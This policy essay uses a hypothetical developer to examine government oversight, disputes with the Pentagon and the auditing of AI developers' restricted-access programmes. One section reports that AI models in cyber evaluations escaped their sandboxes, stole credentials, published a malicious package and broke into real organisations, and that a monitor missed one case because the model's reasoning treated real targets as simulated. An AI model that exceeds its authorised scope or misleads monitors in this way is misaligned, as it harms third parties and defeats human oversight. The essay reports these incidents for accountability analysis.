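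Halden's safety team does some of its most useful work just before a release, when it tests the finished safeguards. If the limit on employees kept that team away from Lantern for the 30 days, the government might learn more about the model's dangers while Halden learned less. Halden should ask for a written exception for the staff who test and repair safeguards.

The framework excludes open models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller companies worry customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that concern Washington most, though a voluntary American review would probably not have reached them anyway.

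Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and attackers would learn what the agency thinks is possible. But disclosing the steps in a review, the official in charge and the criteria for choosing partners wouldn't show anyone how to carry out an attack. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the framework isn't classified but the administration didn't intend to broadcast it.

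Critics from different political camps have objected to this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight to a civilian agency. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left and right asked in September for the framework to be published. The White House still hadn't released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

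Later that month the administration added a public agreement with no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which promises independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the agreement's four main goals, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside auditors, according to Semafor reporting cited in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

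### The government's part in choosing users

According to a commentary on Mondaq, the executive order gives the government a role in deciding both whether a model needs special treatment and who gets early access to it. Anthropic already reviews every application for Specialized Access, its most permissive tier, together with the US government. Project Glasswing members don't need new approval for current models. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

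It makes sense to involve the government here because a mistaken approval in this tier could do serious harm, and intelligence agencies may know about hidden owners who don't appear in a business register.

Anthropic's program guide doesn't name the government agency that takes part or explain whether it can veto an applicant. A rejected company can't tell whether Anthropic doubted its evidence or an official objected to its country. Officials could also favor friendly companies. There is no sign that this has happened, but outsiders can't check because the process is unpublished.

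Halden could use the government's knowledge and still make its own decision. It would ask the government to submit any objection in writing within 30 days and to cite a ground from Halden's published list, such as hidden ownership or a risk of diversion. If no objection arrived in time, Halden would decide on the evidence it had. It would tell a rejected applicant which ground applied and that the government had raised it, unless the law forbade this. Each year it would publish how many objections it had received and how many it had followed. If the government wanted a binding veto, it would have to issue a legal order, which a court could at least in principle review.

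Government teams can also apply as users. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a government red team for much the same evidence as a company's in-house team, but does not require proof that its employer runs a serious security program. This exemption is reasonable for verifying identity, since a ministry is rarely a shell company, but harder to justify for security, because a thief who takes over a ministry's account gets the same exploits as one who takes over a bank's.

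### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion.

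In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, and Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

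Unlike the Commerce Department in June, Hegseth stated his demand and a deadline before he acted. Anthropic knew what it had to do to avoid the penalty and decided not to.

The designation also restricted what contractors could use in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the government's first announcement against Anthropic in February.

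Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had used two separate legal powers. It won in San Francisco on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

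On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other power, a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems presented a national security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

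Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Their views of the facts are much harder to reconcile, since one court saw a risk and the other considered it a pretext. In practice, the appeals court's decision lets the exclusion continue.

The effect may spread beyond military work. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, objects that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A company that does a tenth of its business with the Pentagon may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to maintain separate tools for its Pentagon work.

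### Whether a vendor may limit lawful uses

Eastman (2026) gives a sympathetic account of the government's position in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*. Its central argument is that the military needs reliable suppliers and shouldn't have to depend on one whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. On this view, an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's lawyers to decide whether a request counts as mass surveillance.

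Another argument concerns democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but the public does not elect Anthropic's managers. If 20 suppliers each banned two uses, the armed forces would have to follow up to 40 private rules on top of the law.

On the other side, a company can normally decide what it sells and on what terms. A developer may also know that its model is too unreliable to choose targets without a person checking, whether or not the law permits that use. And "lawful" is a weak limit when the customer is the state. Officials often interpret the law themselves, sometimes in secret, and much surveillance law was written when people had to read what the government collected. A program that could read all of it would remove a practical limit that legislators may have taken for granted.

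The reliability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another vendor, and one was available, but it doesn't justify punishing the company the Pentagon leaves. The democratic argument seems strongest against vague limits that a company interprets during the contract, and weakest against a short list that both sides read before signing. Anthropic also isn't the only vendor that limits lawful government work. OpenAI bars government users of its cyber program from offensive operations.

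An "any lawful use" clause would also make most of Halden's rules useless for that customer, because the approved use would be whatever the law allows. Halden couldn't treat an unexpected exploit as a sign of misuse, because the agency could always reply that the work was lawful, and Halden would usually have no way to check. If Halden accepts such a clause at all, it should offer only the public model, with the public safeguards on.

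Halden can meet the worry about reliability without giving up its limits. A contract with a defense ministry could include these terms:

- The contract lists every prohibited use, with examples, and Halden can't add to the list before renewal.
- If the two sides disagree about whether a use is on the list, a named official and a named Halden executive decide within 24 hours. Work that had already begun continues in the meantime, unless it is plainly on the list.
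- If either side ends the contract over such a disagreement, the ministry keeps access for permitted uses for 180 days while it changes supplier.
- The ministry can decline to renew but can't penalize Halden for refusing a prohibited use.

No contract can fully guarantee the last term, because a government can use powers that its purchasing officers never mentioned, but the term would still give Halden a document to show a judge. The second term is risky for Halden because a ministry could do a day of questionable work before anybody stopped it. That risk seems reasonable to accept in order to assure the ministry that Halden won't switch off Lantern halfway through an operation over a disputed word.

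### How the cutoff looks from abroad

For foreign customers, the main issue in the June case was their dependence on American AI. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed that the European Union needed its own AI. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened American allies' cyber defenses. The first partners to get Mythos 5 back were American, so an allied government that had done nothing wrong stayed cut off longer than an American bank. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the new framework.

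A careful foreign customer has to consider whether the US government will force Anthropic to withdraw access, just as Anthropic considers whether a foreign government could compel access. A health ministry that puts the chance of another cutoff at 10% a year should expect a 41% chance of at least one within five years. The ministry may still sign, because the model could find hundreds of flaws before any cutoff, but it would be unwise to let its other tools lapse.

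The ministry could instead run an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers, where nobody else could switch it off. It would probably give up some capability, and it would have to do its own monitoring. A government could also pay for a domestic model, but that takes years and a great deal of money. Each ministry that adopts an alternative also slightly weakens the threat of expulsion from Lantern.

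Halden can't promise foreign customers that the US government won't cut off their access. Moving its servers to Europe wouldn't help, since Lutnick's letter required a license both to send the models abroad and to let foreigners use them. But Halden can limit the damage by delivering each finding as soon as it confirms it, so that a cutoff doesn't leave a hospital waiting for a report on flaws that Lantern has already found. It could also tell customers about an order within an hour, unless the law forbids it, and help each one choose a fallback model in advance.

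## Checking that the developer enforces its own rules

When no government steps in, Halden alone decides whether a customer has broken its rules and what the penalty is. Halden also wrote those rules and depends on its customers' fees. Suppose its largest reseller brings in $40 million a year and the hospital-software firm brings in $100,000. Expelling the reseller would cost Halden 400 times as much as expelling the firm, but third parties would suffer most of the harm if either customer misused its access.

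Competition can push a developer to enforce its rules more strictly. Anthropic sells its own security scanner, so some of the security firms in its program are also its rivals, and it could remove one by reading the terms strictly. An outsider who learns only that Halden suspended a security firm can't tell whether Halden was protecting the public or its own product.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while winning the race it proposed to slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* repeats an allegation that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk and released it without some of the safeguards that critics say the rating required. If the allegation is true, OpenAI didn't follow its own written rule when the rule became inconvenient,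 perhaps because the wording left room for argument.

### When the developer's model is the intruder

A developer's rules are hardest for it to enforce when the developer itself causes the harm. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during exercises that required them to break into a practice machine and find hidden information. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

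Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company's credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed.

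Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to do this without the owner's permission. Under Halden's rules, a customer whose AI agent did it would have no authorization record and would lose its tier for at least 60 days. Usage terms don't bind the developer, so Anthropic chose its own response. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, contacted the victims and published an account. It said it has a "blameless postmortem culture", which means it looks for causes rather than people to blame. People speak more freely that way, and the company probably learned more. But a customer that had broken into three organizations probably couldn't settle the matter with a postmortem alone.

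Anthropic looked for problems before anyone complained. The first two victims it contacted hadn't noticed the break-ins, which might have gone undiscovered without that search. But Anthropic was a little slow to tell them. It stopped its tests on a Thursday, after finding suspicious records, and notified the victims the following Monday. That is a day longer than Halden gives its customers to report a suspicion.

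Anthropic also corrected an account that had been too favorable to its models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. An outside investigator might have reached that conclusion sooner. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

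In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include no internet access by default, prompts that state which systems are in scope, and continuous monitoring. In August it was preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5. Anthropic says it follows the testing practices too, but the announcement specifies no consequence if it doesn't.

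Halden should publish a schedule for itself. If one of its models or employees enters an outside system without authorization, Halden would do the following:

- tell the owner within 24 hours;
- pay the owner's cleanup costs without asking for proof of negligence;
- publish an account within 30 days;
- stop that kind of test, and delay any release that depends on it, until an outside auditor confirms that Halden has fixed the cause.

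The payment matters most to the victim, who has no contract with Halden and would otherwise have to sue. Halden could let its customers enforce the schedule by writing it into their contracts and allowing them to leave with a refund if Halden doesn't follow it.

### Figures that would show enforcement

To judge how Halden treats its customers, an outsider would need figures for the access program alone. These should cover applications, refusals and the reasons for them, flags, confirmed breaches, suspensions, appeals, and successful appeals. Halden should also give the typical and longest times for each step.

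Totals can hide favoritism. Suppose Halden reports that it confirmed 40 breaches in a year and applied the scheduled response to 36 of them. That looks good until the figures are split by size of customer:

| Customers | Confirmed breaches | Scheduled response applied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Other 190 | 35 | 35 | 100% |
| All | 40 | 36 | 90% |

Halden could make even this table look better by never confirming a breach against a large customer, so it should also publish how many investigations it closed in each group without finding a breach. Reviewers sometimes dismiss valid warnings even when they have no customer to protect. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer. Those staff had more warnings than they could handle. A reviewer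 at Halden might have the same problem and also face pressure from the sales team.

Anthropic publishes its grounds for refusing applicants, its target review times and a detailed count of the software flaws its models have found. Its misuse reports and OpenAI's are good evidence that both companies ban people, but readers can't tell from them how often either company learned of a breach and did nothing. Anthropic has also promised to show the US government its reports on attackers before publishing them, which helps officials understand the attackers more than judge Anthropic.

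In a program with 200 members, a figure such as "one bank suspended" could identify the bank. Halden could publish grouped figures twice a year and give the exact ones to an auditor.

### Auditors, planted violations and outside appeals

An auditor could draw 50 closed cases at random, decide each one from the evidence, and compare the results with Halden's decisions. The sample would almost certainly include a mishandled case if Halden had mishandled one in ten, but the chance would be only about 64% if it had mishandled one in 50. The auditor should therefore also read every case involving the ten largest customers.

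Checking that a developer enforces its own rules requires a good deal of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, including whether its monitors cover every deployment and how it responds to worrying behavior. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this work itself, but the point is sound, since testing Lantern can't show whether Halden let its reseller go unpunished.

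In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk.

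METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may justify redacting research results, but not the number of customers a company suspended. Halden's contract with its auditor should let Halden redact only customers' names, customers' secrets and its own detection methods.

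SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (as METR itself discloses), and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The May review is some evidence that the ties haven't silenced METR. Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority is the most serious objection, because an auditor that the company can dismiss has to consider whether it will be invited back.

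An unpaid auditor does not depend financially on the developer it audits. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. That can work for a single incident, but an annual audit of 200 customers needs a budget. Under Anthropic's proposal for federal rules, as The Decoder describes it, evaluators would be rated and assigned to developers, so that no company could choose the most lenient one. Halden could do something similar now by paying a fixed fee to an outside body that chooses the auditor and has the sole power to dismiss it.

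Closed cases can't reveal breaches that nobody noticed, so the auditor should also plant some. It would use accounts at cooperating members to break Halden's rules, with the auditor's own servers as the targets. It would then record whether Halden noticed, how long Halden took, and whether the response matched the schedule. Only one or two people at Halden would know about the tests. If Halden caught 27 of 30 planted violations, its true detection rate for violations like these would probably be between 73% and 98%. That range is too wide to distinguish a good system from an excellent one, but thirty tests are enough to identify a bad one.

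Anthropic tried something close to this when it checked whether its monitors would have caught the summer's break-ins. Its new real-time monitors caught the behavior reliably, and Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. But another new monitor, which reads records afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A dishonest customer could mislead a human reviewer in the same way, by describing a real target as a practice server. Some of the planted violations should therefore include a plausible excuse.

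Planted violations test only the kinds of misuse that the auditor thought of. They are also a poor test of whether Halden would enforce its rules against a major customer, because an auditor can't pose as Halden's largest reseller. The real reseller would have to stage a breach without telling Halden's sales team, and it would probably agree only if its contract required it to.

An outside appeals panel mainly corrects decisions that are too harsh, because customers don't appeal against lenient ones. Halden already sends a suspension to an outside arbitrator if it misses its own deadline, and a standing panel could hear every suspension and termination that a customer disputes. But if Halden had ignored the engineer's scan, the hospital-software firm would have had no reason to appeal, and the competitor would have had nowhere to complain. The panel should therefore also hear anyone who can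 show signs that a breach harmed them and that Halden did nothing about it for 30 days.

Few bodies are ready to do this work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for regulating advanced AI and found that most of what the proposal needed to work, including institutions to assess developers, didn't exist yet. Halden might therefore have to start with a retired judge and two security experts.

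### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on large AI developers, and the European Union's AI Act covers developers that operate in the EU. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the New York duties and compares them with California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | Timing | Main duties or powers |
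|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits of large developers |
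| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Transparency and risk reduction; the European Commission can investigate and impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |

These laws weren't designed for disputes over access. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The engineer's scan falls far below those thresholds.

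A drafter can still use SB 53, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to the text quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). If Halden's framework named the access rules and the consequence schedule as safeguards against catastrophic cyberattacks, excusing its reseller could break state law as well as a promise. Halden could still weaken the rules, but it would have to do so publicly. If the framework left out the rules and the schedule, the duty to comply wouldn't cover them. For example, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview wasn't made under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a duty to follow that policy wouldn't have required it.

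The fines may also be too small to change a developer's decision. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any such developer's revenue. If expelling its reseller would cost Halden $40 million a year, paying the fine would be cheaper. A European fine of 3% of sales would be $60 million for a developer with $2 billion in sales, which would change the decision if Halden thought the fine was likely.

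The summer's break-ins may become the first test of the EU's enforcement powers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December or slip to January. They had not begun as of 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organizations in the EU, and was still assessing the companies' replies.

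It isn't clear that the Act applies, because it exempts research and the models broke out during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A restricted access program should be easier to bring under the Act, because serving 200 outside organizations is hardly internal research. Even then, the Commission would have to show that lax enforcement of usage terms breached a duty to reduce risk.

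### Amodei's evaluators and Sacks's objection

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law with five elements, including audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies. In September, Amodei had said the evaluators would report incidents and check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is weak while the arrangement is voluntary, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. A law could require AI companies to give evaluators access. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that the calls for regulation since September had produced no new laws, so METR's access to Anthropic still depends on Anthropic's consent.

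David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models businesses now use. He is right about the costs, since a $5 million audit is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion but half of revenue for one that earns $10 million.

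A revenue threshold like New York's would solve most of this problem, because the same audit would cost a developer just above the threshold about 1% of its revenue. But it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model, and safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

The rules should require an audit when a developer's model reaches a capability threshold in independent tests, and the size of the audit should depend on how many customers the developer serves. Requiring audits of every restricted access program instead would give developers a reason to release a dangerous model to everyone, since they would then have no program to audit. Most of the custom models Sacks has in mind would never reach the threshold, and a startup with five customers and a model as capable as Lantern would need an audit that lasts days instead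 of months.
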